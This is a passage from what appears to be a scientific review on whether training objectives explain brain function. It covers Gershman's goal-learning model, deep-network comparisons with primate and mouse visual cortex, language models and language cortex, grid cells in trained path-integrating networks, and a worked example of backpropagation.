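Gershman's formula is meant to answer that further question, but its answer depends on the person's history. V̂ is what someone currently expects, which depends on their experience and on how their brain generalises from it. Two people with the same subjective function would choose different goals if only one had already learned to juggle. The subjective function explains how each of them chooses, but predicting a particular choice also requires knowing what that person has learned.

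A learner that sets its own goals still has a fixed objective. Gershman notes that one can always rewrite a two-level learner as an ordinary one with a single unchanging reward, if the description of its situation includes its internal state. Theorists have long treated hunger this way, as part of the environment in which the brain makes decisions. Gershman cites Keramati and Gutkin, and *Where does value come from?* by Juechems and Summerfield (2019), as examples. Because the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, evidence for the second level has to come from people's behavior.

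The best reason to take the second level seriously is that people persist with a goal after a better one has become available. A learner that first fixes a goal and then works out how to reach it will often do this, whereas one that weighed all its options together at every moment should switch. Cushman and Morris (2015) found that people tended to head efficiently for a goal that had paid off before, even when this was not the best policy overall. Their results fit Gershman's model and a model that learns the values of goals by ordinary TD learning equally well. An experiment could distinguish the two by measuring how well people expect to do at several unfamiliar tasks, training them on one until it no longer surprises them, and then letting them choose. The TD model predicts that they will go back to the task that has paid off, while a pure form of Gershman's rule predicts that they will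 leave it.

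## Visual cortex and networks trained to recognise objects

Researchers who study dopamine, birdsong and salt appetite look for a signal in the animal that scores its behaviour. Research on the visual cortex is usually less direct. Researchers train an artificial network on an objective they choose, then check whether its units respond to pictures as brain cells do. If they do, the objective may help explain the cells, even though nobody has found a signal in the animal that represents it.

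### Scoring a network against a brain

Most of this work concerns the ventral stream, a series of cortical areas that primates use to recognise objects. It runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), and each area responds to more complex features than the one before. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) describes how Brain-Score, a public benchmark, compares a network with these areas. It uses recordings from 88 electrodes in V4 and 168 in IT, taken from monkeys that saw 2,560 images, and the network processes the same images. For each electrode, a regression on 90% of the images finds the weighted sum of the network's units that best fits the recorded response. The researchers then use that weighted sum to predict the responses to the other 10% and correlate the predictions with the recordings.

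Suppose the regression gives two units the weights 3 and −1. If a new image activates them at 4 and 2, the predicted response is 3 × 4 − 1 × 2 = 10 impulses per second. Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because recordings are noisy. The benchmark therefore divides each correlation by the highest one the noise allows, so a correlation of 0.6 with a maximum of 0.8 becomes a score of 0.75.

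A layer may have thousands of units, and a regression with that much freedom can fit the noise. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, use the standard remedy, which is to choose the weights W that minimise

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where X is the network's activity and Y the brain's. The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily.

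Representational similarity analysis requires no fitting. For every pair of images, researchers calculate how different the network's two responses are, do the same for the brain, and correlate the two lists. If the differences for dog–cat, dog–car and cat–car are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8 in the network and 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8 in the brain, the dog and cat are the most similar pair in both, but the order of the other two pairs is reversed, so the rank correlation is 0.5.

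This line of research began in 2014, when Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting responses in monkey visual cortex. The networks were not trained on neural data, although the regression linking their units to cells was fitted to it. According to *STSBench*, later work found that early layers predict V1 best and later layers predict V4 and IT best.

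Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, recount another early finding, that a network trained only to classify objects matched neural responses better than one trained directly to predict them. This seemed to show that object recognition was an organising principle of the visual system. The comparison now looks less decisive, because *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* reports that networks trained only on human brain scans rival the best task-trained ones in several higher visual areas. Those scans recorded responses to a large and varied set of images, so the earlier network trained to predict neural responses may have done worse partly because it had too few recordings to learn from.

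### Does the objective deserve the credit?

Animals don't learn to see from a million labelled photographs, and self-supervised networks don't need labels either. The most successful kind for this purpose uses a contrastive objective. The network is given two altered versions of the same photograph, for example cropped or recoloured, and learns to produce similar outputs for them and different outputs for other photographs. A common form of the loss treats this as choosing the matching version from several options, much like predicting the next word. If the matching version has a similarity score of 2 and two other photographs each score 0, the probability of the right answer is e² / (e² + 1 + 1) = 0.79, and the loss is −ln 0.79 = 0.24. A network that gave all three the same score would have a loss of ln 3 = 1.10.

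In 2021, Zhuang and colleagues compared recordings from monkeys with networks trained without labels. Contrastive networks predicted the responses of cells in V1, V4 and IT as well as networks trained with labels did. Networks that learned to reconstruct images, predict the next frame of a video or add colour did worse. Training on video from cameras worn by infants also worked, though the predictions were weaker. *A Visual Encoding Model Based on Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* made a similar comparison with human brain scans, using the same architecture trained with and without labels. The version trained without labels did as well or slightly better.

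Labels are therefore unnecessary, but networks in such studies often differ in several ways at once. Conwell and colleagues (2024) varied architecture, objective and training images separately. According to *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026), they found that very different architectures could match the brain about equally well, and that the variety of training images had the most consistent influence on the match.

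Other experiments also show that the training images matter, though more of them is not always better. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* trained two architectures on four image collections. Training on ImageNet's million photographs produced better predictions of neural responses than training on 1.8 million pictures of places, 400 million captioned images or 3.5 billion images from Instagram. The networks trained on captioned images also had a different objective, matching pictures to text, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of the images. In *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, networks trained on varied photographs predicted responses in human visual areas better than the same network trained only on faces. Gokce and Schrimpf found that training on handwritten digits barely improved a network's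 score.

Raugel and colleagues varied the amount of training, the network size and the type of training image within a single family of self-supervised networks. Training raised the correlation with human brain scans, averaged over the measured points, from 0.03 to 0.09. Making the network about 50 times larger raised it from 0.096 to 0.107. They also trained three copies of one network, each on 10 million images of one type: everyday photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells. The type of image affected the match with the brain. The largest networks trained on the most everyday photographs matched it best.

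Mehta and Bonner (2026) tested the objective most directly, in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*. They trained hundreds of networks, and within each comparison they kept the architecture, images and settings the same and changed only the labels. To make eight classes, they took an existing network's representation of the ImageNet photographs, found the three directions along which it varied most, and split the photographs at the median of each, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groups. A label from eight classes carries at most 3 bits, compared with about 10 for a label from 1,000. Yet networks trained on as few as eight classes matched monkey IT and the human ventral stream at least as well as those trained on 1,000.

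Mehta and Bonner saw similar trends with labels they made by hand and with broad categories taken from a dictionary database. This suggests that the results did not depend on taking labels from a network that had already learned a great deal about objects. But the content of the labels does matter, because when they grouped the photographs by raw pixel values, the networks matched the higher visual areas less well than an untrained network did.

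Training matters much less in V1. Mehta and Bonner's best model of monkey V1 was the untrained network. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) also found that training with labels improved predictions of V1 only modestly over random weights, and that handmade filters tuned to the angle and spacing of edges did substantially better than any learned network. Most of these networks are convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters at every position in the image. The architecture explains much of the match to early vision because this layout already resembles it. The architecture explains the order of the areas less well. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, the best layer for V4 came after the best layer for V1 in most trained networks, but in an untrained network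 the same layer was best for both.

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, suggest why networks trained on so many different objectives resemble the brain. They examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions (patterns of activity across units) in networks with different designs, tasks and training images. The dimensions that best matched the human brain were those that nearly all the networks had learned, and reducing a network to fewer than ten of these hardly changed its similarity to the brain. If they are right, brains and networks resemble each other because both have to process natural images. The match would then be poor evidence for any particular objective, whether recognising objects or telling photographs apart.

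### When better recognition stopped helping

Linsley and colleagues show that neuroscience no longer benefits automatically from progress in computer vision, although the early results implied that it would. On Brain-Score, networks predicted IT better as their ImageNet accuracy rose up to about 70%, where they explained roughly half of the variation in the neural responses. Beyond that, more accurate networks have predicted IT less well.

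Linsley and colleagues also tested a standard library of networks on newer recordings from monkeys. Of these, 111 (30%) recognised objects as accurately as people and another four were more accurate. One of the four, released in 2023, modelled inferior temporal cortex (IT) no better than a small network from 2019. Accuracy and the size of the training set both helped to predict how well the less accurate networks matched IT, but no feature of design or training helped to predict this for the more accurate ones.

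These were networks that other people had built for other purposes, so many things changed as accuracy rose. Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks of their own under controlled conditions and found a plateau instead of a decline. They summarised the results with two curves,

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

where C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. The behavioural score measures whether a network confuses the same objects as primates do. Increasing the computation from 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ operations raises the neural score from 0.42 to only 0.45, while the behavioural score rises from 0.39 to 0.54. With unlimited computation, the neural score would still be 0.48. Gokce and Schrimpf caution that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested. Self-supervised training led to the same plateau, so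 the labels were not to blame.

The plateau poses a problem for the contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions. If the ventral stream is a solution to object recognition, networks that recognise objects better should keep becoming more similar to it. A defender of the principle could reply that beyond human accuracy, ImageNet is no longer the task that the brain evolved or learned to do. This is plausible, as the best networks can exploit details that people ignore. But then researchers have to specify the brain's task independently, instead of choosing whichever task gives the best match. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* found no relationship between a network's ImageNet accuracy and how well the network predicted mouse visual cortex.

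The scores may also have reached the limit of what they can measure. Höfling and colleagues compared 47 networks with brain scans of ten people who watched more than 1,000 short videos. In most brain areas, networks with quite different objectives, architectures and training data scored as well as the best one. With regression, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain activity did. That leaves almost no room for improvement on this measure, though few people would conclude that vision has been explained.

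### The same predictions from different features

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023), Bowers and colleagues object that a network can predict the brain well using features unlike those people use. Suppose a brain cell responds to round objects and a network unit responds to shiny ones. Of 100 photographs, 50 show round objects, 45 of them shiny, and 50 show other objects, five of them shiny. The correlation between the cell's and the unit's responses is 0.8, even though they respond to different features. Testing on new photographs wouldn't reveal the difference if roundness and shininess go together in those as well. Researchers could reveal it by using pictures of dull balls and shiny boxes.

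*Limits to visual representational correspondence* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) compared 14 networks with human brain scans. Some networks fully captured how early visual areas represented photographs of real objects, but none fully captured how either early or later areas represented artificial objects. The same cells in the brain process both kinds of object, so a network that works the way the cortex does should have captured both.

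Linsley and colleagues measured the features more directly. In an online game, people marked the parts of photographs that helped them recognise the object, and the researchers compared these with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The network that matched people best had been trained to resist deliberately misleading images, and it accounted for about half of the variation in people's choices. As accuracy rose further, the match fell sharply, because the networks began to rely on cues such as background textures and even text labels in the pictures.

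This can be consistent with the finding that larger networks behave more like primates, because Gokce and Schrimpf measured which objects a network confuses, whereas Linsley and colleagues measured which parts of the picture it uses. A network might mistake a wolf for a dog, as a person would, but only because the two animals appear against similar backgrounds. Making the same errors is therefore weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than using the same features.

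Similar problems affect the neural scores. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) reports that trained and untrained networks sometimes predict brain responses equally well while capturing different aspects of them. *Representation Biases* warns that networks represent some features much more strongly than others, partly because of how simple or common the features are. Comparisons can then depend mainly on the strongly represented ones, even if weaker ones matter just as much to the computation.

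Researchers who use these networks have responded by making the comparisons harder to pass. Höfling and colleagues test whether a network layer that resembles one brain area also has that area's pattern of similarities to all the other areas. These patterns are very stable across people, but even top-scoring networks often fail to reproduce them. Höfling and colleagues think the older scores may be good enough to identify useful tools for predicting brain activity, but that claims about a shared computation need stronger evidence.

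Linsley and colleagues instead changed the training. They added a second objective that rewarded networks for using the same parts of a picture as people do. These networks handled misleading images more as people do and predicted monkey IT significantly better, although the new objective used no monkey data. This answers part of the objection from Bowers and colleagues, because it is an intervention rather than another correlation. It also suggests that the architecture was not the main obstacle. But the extra objective was based on data from people who could already see, so it cannot explain how anyone learns to use those features.

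### Mice that learned to see without a reward

Comparing a trained network with an adult brain reveals little about how the brain came to respond as it does. In *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* (2025), Zhong, Baptista and colleagues recorded the visual cortex of mice before and after learning, and tested whether the changes depended on reward.

The mice ran on a ball through four-metre virtual corridors whose walls showed textures from photographs, such as leaves or circles. A sound played at a random point in each corridor. For one group, water then became available in only one of the two corridors, and after about two weeks these mice licked in anticipation only in that corridor. A second group ran through the same corridors for similar periods but never got water there and was not kept thirsty. A third group saw only stripes.

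The researchers recorded between 20,547 and 89,577 cells at a time, in V1 and the higher visual areas around it. For each cell they calculated d′, the difference between its average responses in the two corridors relative to how much its responses vary. If a cell averages 5 in one corridor and 4 in the other, with a standard deviation of 2 in both, its d′ is 0.5. They counted a cell as selective if its d′ was at least 0.3 in either direction.

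After training, many more cells were selective in the medial areas, the higher visual areas nearest the middle of the brain. The same change occurred in the mice that got no water, but not in those that saw stripes. The lateral areas did not change, and the share of selective cells in V1 changed little. This comparison involved only four rewarded mice, nine that got no water and three that saw stripes, though each mouse provided tens of thousands of cells.

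The unrewarded mice also learned finer distinctions. Both groups were later shown a second leaf corridor, made from a different part of the same photograph, where no mouse got water. The rewarded mice licked there at first but eventually stopped. In both groups, the cortex's representations of the two leaf corridors became more distinct, even though the unrewarded mice had nothing to gain from telling them apart.

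One signal did depend on reward. In areas towards the front of the visual cortex, some cells in the rewarded mice became active in the corridor that led to water and fell silent when the water arrived. Their activity began to rise several seconds before the first lick, so it was not just a by-product of licking. In the second leaf corridor, the activity was higher on runs when the mouse licked. Zhong and colleagues interpret it as a prediction of reward and suggest it may help the mice learn the task.

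If exposure alone prepares the cortex, it should speed up later learning. To test this, the researchers let 11 new mice run through textured corridors without reward for ten days, while seven others ran through striped ones and five had no such experience. All the mice then trained for five days with water as a reward. Those that already knew the textures began to distinguish the corridors on the first day of active training, but the other two groups did not. By the fifth day all three groups did well. Tolman's rats had similarly benefited from exploring a maze without reward, but these results also link the benefit to changes in particular cortical areas.

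The experiment is strong evidence that the visual cortex did not need water rewards to learn, but weaker evidence that no reward was involved. Mice might find new sights or running itself rewarding, just as a young finch practises without food and appears to generate its own reward. Testing this would require blocking dopamine during the runs without water and checking whether the medial areas still change.

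### Does "self-supervised" explain the change?

Describing this learning as self-supervised or unsupervised does not identify a loss, and there are several candidates. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* concludes that a contrastive objective gives the most accurate model of mouse visual cortex. *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* reports the closest match for a different objective, predicting the next moment of visual input from the last few. The two studies compared different sets of models, so both may be correct about the models they tested. Simple adaptation to frequently seen images might also explain some of the changes without any objective.

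The two leaf corridors could help to narrow the choice of objective. In the usual contrastive training, a network learns to treat two crops of one photograph as alike. The leaf corridors were crops of one photograph, yet the cortex of the mice learned to separate them. A contrastive objective that treats images seen close together in time as alike would fit better, because the mice never saw the two corridors at the same moment. To test this properly, researchers would have to fix a model in advance, run it through the same corridors and check whether it predicted both the separation and its concentration in the medial areas.

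An objective would also explain more if someone found how synapses change to meet it. *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations* proposes a learning rule and uses it to simulate an earlier experiment on monkeys, in which cells in IT changed their tuning after the monkeys repeatedly saw certain images one after another. Zhong and colleagues did not measure synapses and leave the search for the learning rule to future work.

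Some evidence suggests that objectives can also predict changes in the primate brain. In *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026) extend the approach from matching adult brains to predicting the changes that follow when monkeys train on objects. This is a harder test, because a network that merely shares features common to all natural images has no particular reason to pass it.

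The mouse study also included two mice raised in complete darkness, whose data the researchers pooled with the rest because they saw no differences. Two animals are too few to settle anything, but if the result held up, this kind of learning would depend less on early visual experience, and perhaps more on innate structure, than one might expect.

### Language models and language cortex

Researchers can't control the language a child hears the way they can control nearly everything a mouse sees in a virtual corridor, so the evidence on language comes mainly from comparing trained models with adult brains. In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf and colleagues fitted language models to recordings of people reading or listening, as others fit vision models to IT. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain responses better. On one interpretation,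 the brain's language areas have the same objective as the models.

Antonello and Huth objected, in *Predictive coding or just feature discovery?*, that the models may match the brain because they learn useful features, not because they predict. A model can better predict the word after "the keys to the cabinet" if it represents "keys" as the plural subject. A listener needs the same information to understand the sentence, whether or not their brain predicts the next word. Any objective that required these features could therefore produce a similar match.

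Results from vision strengthen this objection. Networks with many different objectives match the visual cortex about equally well, and according to Chen and Bonner, the features they share with the brain are the ones they share with each other. *Representation Biases* points out that language models also represent some features much more strongly than others, so a high score may be weak evidence about the subtler parts of grammar.

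Researchers could adapt Mehta and Bonner's approach to separate the two explanations by training language models with the same architecture on the same text and changing only the objective. The models would learn to predict the next word, fill in a missing word, or judge whether two sentences belong together. If next-word prediction itself matters, the models trained on it should match brain responses best even when all the models represent grammar and meaning equally well. If useful features matter instead, that advantage should disappear once the researchers account for those features.

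## Grid cells and networks trained to track position

Cells in visual cortex respond to so many different features that researchers need statistical scores to compare them with a network. Some cells that animals use to navigate fire in a far more regular pattern, and researchers can see at a glance whether a network has reproduced it. This makes these cells a good test of whether an objective can explain what single cells do.

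### A lattice of firing places

Grid cells are in the medial entorhinal cortex, which provides input to the hippocampus. As a rat wanders over an open floor, each cell fires at many separate places. *Network mechanisms of grid cells* (Moser, Moser and Roudi, 2014) describes these places as a triangular array covering all the space available to the animal. Each place has six nearest neighbours, so researchers also call the pattern hexagonal. Edvard and May-Britt Moser's laboratory discovered the pattern in 2005. Place cells, which are in the hippocampus, fire at only one or several places, with no regular arrangement.

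Grid cells are grouped into modules. The cells in a module have lattices with the same spacing and orientation, shifted relative to one another. A rodent has only a handful of modules, according to *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026), a review of theories about why grid cells exist. The spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next.

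Most researchers think grid cells help with path integration, which means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. Suppose a rat leaves its nest and runs east at 30 centimetres a second for two seconds, then north at 40 centimetres a second for two seconds. It is now 60 centimetres east and 80 centimetres north of the nest. Even in the dark, it can work out the direction back to the nest and the straight-line distance, which is 100 centimetres.

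Modules make this updating simple. Suppose a rat on a straight track has one module with a spacing of 30 centimetres and another with a spacing of 40. Each module represents only how far the rat has gone past the last point of that module's lattice, so at 50 centimetres the values are 20 and 10. If the rat runs another 25 centimetres, each module adds 25 and starts again from zero on reaching its own spacing. This gives 15 and 35, the correct values for 75 centimetres. Each module updates without information from the other, yet the pair of values repeats only every 120 centimetres. If the cells fired at irregular places instead, the brain would have to learn separately how each combination of active cells should change with each movement.

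Experimental evidence supports the link between grid cells and path integration. When researchers removed NMDA receptors, which many synapses need for plasticity, from a region that includes the entorhinal cortex, grid firing broke down but other spatial cells kept working, and the mice got worse at path integration. Dorrell and Whittington call the behavioural evidence specific and strong. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, are more cautious, because it is hard to separate grid cells cleanly from the rest of the region. Even if grid cells do track position, other codes could too, so the experiment doesn't explain why the brain uses a triangular lattice.

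### Lattices in trained networks

In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained networks to work out their position in a simulated arena from velocity alone. Some units became active in a grid-like pattern, and others along borders or in bands. Neuroscientists had already recorded cells of all these types in animals. Cueva and Wei suggested that such cells may be a natural way to represent space efficiently. Banino and colleagues reported in *Nature* the same year that grid-like units emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate.

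Sorscher and colleagues found problems with both results. Cueva and Wei's lattices were square. The units in Banino's network were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise, and the network could not track position outside the arena where it was trained.

Sorscher and colleagues trained networks to output the activity of simulated place cells, and obtained regular triangular lattices under two conditions. First, each target output had to have a centre-surround shape, with a peak at one place and a ring of negative values around it. Second, the network's hidden units, those between input and output, couldn't have negative activity, just as real cells can't.

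Their theory explains why these conditions matter. Let P stand for the targets at every position, and g for one hidden unit's activity at every position, scaled to a fixed overall size. The best g minimises

‖P − ggᵀP‖² + σ(g)

The first term is the error left after reconstructing the targets from this one unit, and σ(g) penalizes negative activity. If the targets cover the arena evenly, the patterns that reconstruct them best are waves, which look like parallel stripes.

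The surround determines the spacing of the stripes. In one dimension, suppose each target is a narrow bump minus another bump that is twice as wide and half as high. If k is the frequency of a wave, measured relative to the width of the narrow bump, the strength of that wave in the target is proportional to

exp(−k²/2) − exp(−2k²)

This is 0 at k = 0, 0.47 at k = 1 and 0.14 at k = 2, so a wave of intermediate spacing has the largest value. Without the surround, only the first part remains, and the values are 1, 0.61 and 0.14. The strongest component is then a uniform level of activity with no stripes.

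On a two-dimensional floor, waves with the best spacing reconstruct the targets equally well whatever direction they run in, so the penalty for negative activity determines which combination of them is best. If each wave varies between −1 and 1, two waves crossing at right angles make a square lattice with peaks of 2 and troughs of −2. Three waves at 60 degrees to one another can make a triangular lattice with peaks of 3 and troughs of only −1.5, so the penalty favours the triangular lattice.

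Sorscher and colleagues confirmed this in three architectures. Broad targets without a surround gave square lattices, targets with a surround gave irregular patterns, and adding a constraint against negative activity gave triangular lattices. One of the three received no velocity signal and did no path integration, but it also formed triangular lattices.

### Eleven thousand networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete asked how often a network trained to path integrate forms grids. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square, giving each its starting position and then its velocities. They varied the architecture, the units' response function, the learning rule, the target and the random starting weights. They concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, which should have made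 grids easier to find.

A network counted as tracking position if its average error was below 10 centimetres. The researchers tested for grid cells by scoring how well a map of each unit's activity matched itself after a 60-degree rotation. A network counted as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit scored above 0.8. Most networks learned to track position, but few passed even this lenient test.

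Whether grids formed depended on the training target. Networks trained to output their coordinates, their distance and direction, or simple bumps of activity did not form grids. Several earlier papers had described their targets as one bump minus another of equal height, but their code used a difference of softmaxes, which rescales the bumps. With the targets as described, no grids appeared. Schaeffer and colleagues then tried 1,086 runs with other bump heights, mostly inside the range where the theory allows lattices. Only one run scored as well as networks trained with the softmax formula, and two more runs with the same settings but different random starts failed.

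Even the networks that formed grids lacked important features of the brain's grids. Almost all of them formed a single module, and the programmer set its spacing by choosing the width of the targets, so the spacing was not a prediction. Real place cells have firing areas of varied size and number. When the researchers gave the targets similar variety, the networks tracked position just as accurately but formed no grids. In the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), Fiete says that relaxing the special requirements on the output usually eliminates the grids, though the networks still solve the task.

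Path integration in a small arena therefore has many solutions. In Cao and Yamins's terms, the task is so easy that it does not determine the mechanism. Yet an earlier study had found that networks of this kind predicted recordings from mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. A network can evidently score high without the right kind of grid code, which is another reason to distrust such scores.

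### The reply and the answer to it

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that hexagonal grids emerge robustly when their theory predicts them, and only then. On this view, the absence of grids in networks trained to output coordinates or simple bumps supports the theory.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that this concedes their main point. They had objected that researchers credited path integration with a pattern that came from the target, not that the networks needed careful tuning. The theory describes which waves a target contains, and it applies equally to a network with no velocity signal.

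Schaeffer and colleagues also challenged the claim of robustness. The reply had shown grids for target widths between 11 and 13 centimetres. They tested widths from 8 to 20 centimetres and found that grids depended strongly on the width, even in networks as large as those in the reply. The other group had also released code that produced square lattices from simple bumps. Those lattices depended on dropout, which randomly switched off half the units during training. With much less dropout, the lattices disappeared, but the network still tracked position well.

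The reply reasonably defends the theory as an account of which targets can produce lattices, although in the 1,086 runs a suitable target was often not enough. It does not justify the claim that lattices result from learning to path integrate. Dorrell and Whittington think the theory can survive the sensitivity to settings, since the brain could have the right ones. They see a more serious problem in the shape of the targets, because simple bumps fit recorded place cells better than bumps with a negative surround do.

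### Better objectives

In 2023, Schaeffer and a larger group proposed a different objective, using a self-supervised model with no place-cell targets. Dorrell and Whittington describe it as a network in which each movement selects the weights that turn the current pattern of activity into the next. Training separates the patterns for different positions, keeps the distance between patterns for nearby positions proportional to the distance between those positions, and limits the network's capacity. Unlike the earlier networks, the network forms several modules, each with aligned lattices.

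Several modules form because of how the objective separates positions. Suppose the penalty for confusing two positions is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between their patterns of activity. Increasing d from 1 to 2 lowers the penalty from 0.61 to 0.14, while increasing it from 3 to 4 lowers it only from 0.011 to 0.0003. Training therefore concentrates on positions that the network still confuses, and combinations of modules distinguish those well. Simpler objectives, which Dorrell and Whittington call linear, keep rewarding extra distance between positions that are already easy to tell apart.

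In their own simulations, Dorrell and Whittington changed the separation objective and the requirement to path integrate independently. With few cells available, the best codes were:

| Separation objective | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One grid module |
| Nonlinear | Cells with several irregular firing places | Several grid modules |

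This is much better evidence for path integration than the early networks provided, because the grids disappear when only the path integration requirement is removed. Objectives that only encode position can produce triangular lattices in other ways, but the lattices in one population then point in different directions, while path integration aligns them. The explanation still needs a shortage of cells, since place cells are the best code in all four cases when there are enough cells. Dorrell and Whittington are not neutral reviewers, as they helped develop one of the only two models they know of in which several aligned modules emerge as the best solution.

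Researchers have not settled which other ingredients are essential. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) reports that scaling the velocity input is crucial for hexagonal grids in several types of recurrent network. The scaling ensures that a step of a given length changes the network's activity by the same amount in every direction.

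A trained network can also form grid cells without using them. In some standard recurrent networks, units with striped firing patterns do the path integration, and the network can track position without its grid cells. Dorrell and Whittington credit Chu and colleagues (2025) with explaining this. The network splits the two-dimensional problem into two one-dimensional ones, solves each with a set of striped units, and builds the grids from the stripes because its training targets require them. Brains appear to track position by a different mechanism.

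### Grids from wiring alone

Theorists had already obtained grids without training a network. In Yoram Burak and Ila Fiete's *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008), a model network uses a rat's velocity and heading to track the rat's position accurately, and it reproduces grid-like firing. The model is an attractor network, so its activity settles into stable patterns as in a Hopfield network, but Burak and Fiete set its connections by hand.

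In a typical design, the cells form a sheet, and each cell excites its near neighbours and inhibits cells further away. Activity settles into evenly spaced bumps in a triangular arrangement. When the rat moves, the velocity signal shifts all the bumps together across the sheet, and a cell fires whenever a bump passes over it. If the bumps are 20 cells apart and move by one cell for every 2 centimetres the rat travels, each cell fires every 40 centimetres. All the cells share this spacing and differ only in when the bumps reach them, so the sheet behaves as a module.

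Cells that respond to both a grid position and a direction of movement push the bumps. A "north" cell receives input from one grid cell and excites another that fires at places slightly further north. When the rat runs north, the "north" cells become more active and the bumps move. Neuroscientists have recorded such cells in the entorhinal cortex. Dorrell and Whittington report that Vollan and colleagues estimated connections from the timing of the cells' impulses and found the shifted pattern that the model requires. None of the trained networks that Dorrell and Whittington review reproduces this mechanism.

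Attractor models also predicted that two grid cells should keep the same relationship in every environment and behavioural state, because the wiring holds the pattern together. Cells that tend to fire together in one room should also do so in another room and even during sleep. Schaeffer and colleagues cite recordings that confirm this. The models also predicted that the activity of a whole module should have the structure of a torus, the surface of a doughnut, because moving far enough in either of two directions brings the bumps back to where they started. This shape appeared in recordings published in 2022. Sorscher and colleagues found a similar shape in their trained networks, so the torus does not show whether the wiring was learned.

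Attractor models explain how a circuit can produce grids, but they assume the wiring that makes the lattice. *Spatial periodicity in grid cell firing* argues that they therefore don't explain why grid cells exist. The early trained networks, which seemed to fill this gap, make a similar assumption in their training target. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a centre-surround target has nearly the same mathematical effect on training as nearby excitation and more distant inhibition have on an attractor network.

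### When a matching pattern supports an objective

When a trained network shows a pattern known from the brain, the result supports the network's training objective only if no other design choice built the pattern in and other objectives fail to produce it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of networks with centre-surround targets form a triangular lattice whether or not they path integrate. Finding the lattice then gives no reason to favour path integration. If 90% of the networks that path integrate have aligned lattices, compared with 5% of the others, finding aligned lattices favours path integration by 18 to 1. Alignment is therefore more informative than the lattice, although the early results became famous for the lattice.

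Even this kind of evidence concerns what the circuit is good for, not how an animal acquires it. Sorscher and colleagues say they used backpropagation only to find networks that path integrate, not to show how grid cells develop. The wiring could come from learning, gene-guided development, or both.

Predicting what happens in unfamiliar conditions is a stricter test of a theory than reproducing a lattice that modellers already know about. The newer theories predict that neighbouring modules should be rotated by small angles relative to each other, which matches measurements. But they also predict regular lattices in three dimensions, whereas recordings from animals moving through three-dimensional space found irregularly scattered firing locations. This may be because the circuit is specialised for flat surfaces. If so, knowing that its objective is to track position would not be enough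 to predict how it behaves in three dimensions.

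## How errors might reach individual cortical cells

Research on grid cells has largely not explained how a circuit's synapses reach the right strengths. One possible explanation is dopamine, which conveys a score for an outcome to many cells at once. That signal seems insufficient in the cortex, where a synapse early in a chain of areas affects behaviour only through many other cells. Artificial networks have the same problem, which engineers solve with backpropagation.

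### Each cell's share of the error

Suppose a network has one input, two hidden cells (cells between the input and the output) and one output. The input is 1 and reaches both hidden cells through weights of 1, so each has an activity of 1. Cell A connects to the output with a weight of 2 and cell B with a weight of −1. The output is therefore 2 − 1 = 1. The target is 2, so the error, output minus target, is −1 and the loss is ½.

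Backpropagation multiplies this error by each hidden cell's outgoing weight. Cell A's share is 2 × (−1) = −2, so more activity in A would lower the loss. Cell B's share is −1 × (−1) = +1, so B should become less active. With a learning rate of 0.1, the incoming weights change to 1.2 for A and 0.9 for B. The outgoing weights follow the simpler rule for a single unit and become 2.1 and −0.9. The output rises to 2.1 × 1.2 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.71, and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.04.

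In a deeper network, the same calculation runs backwards one layer at a time. A cell's share is the sum of the shares of the cells it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) explains that the procedure is efficient because it calculates one error per cell and reuses it for all the cell's incoming weights. The whole gradient therefore takes about as much computation as running the network forwards once.

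If A and B had each received a signal of −1, both incoming weights would have risen to 1.1. With the outgoing weights unchanged, the output would have reached only 1.1, rather than the 1.5 produced by separate shares, because the changes in A and B partly cancel.

### Learning from one broadcast signal

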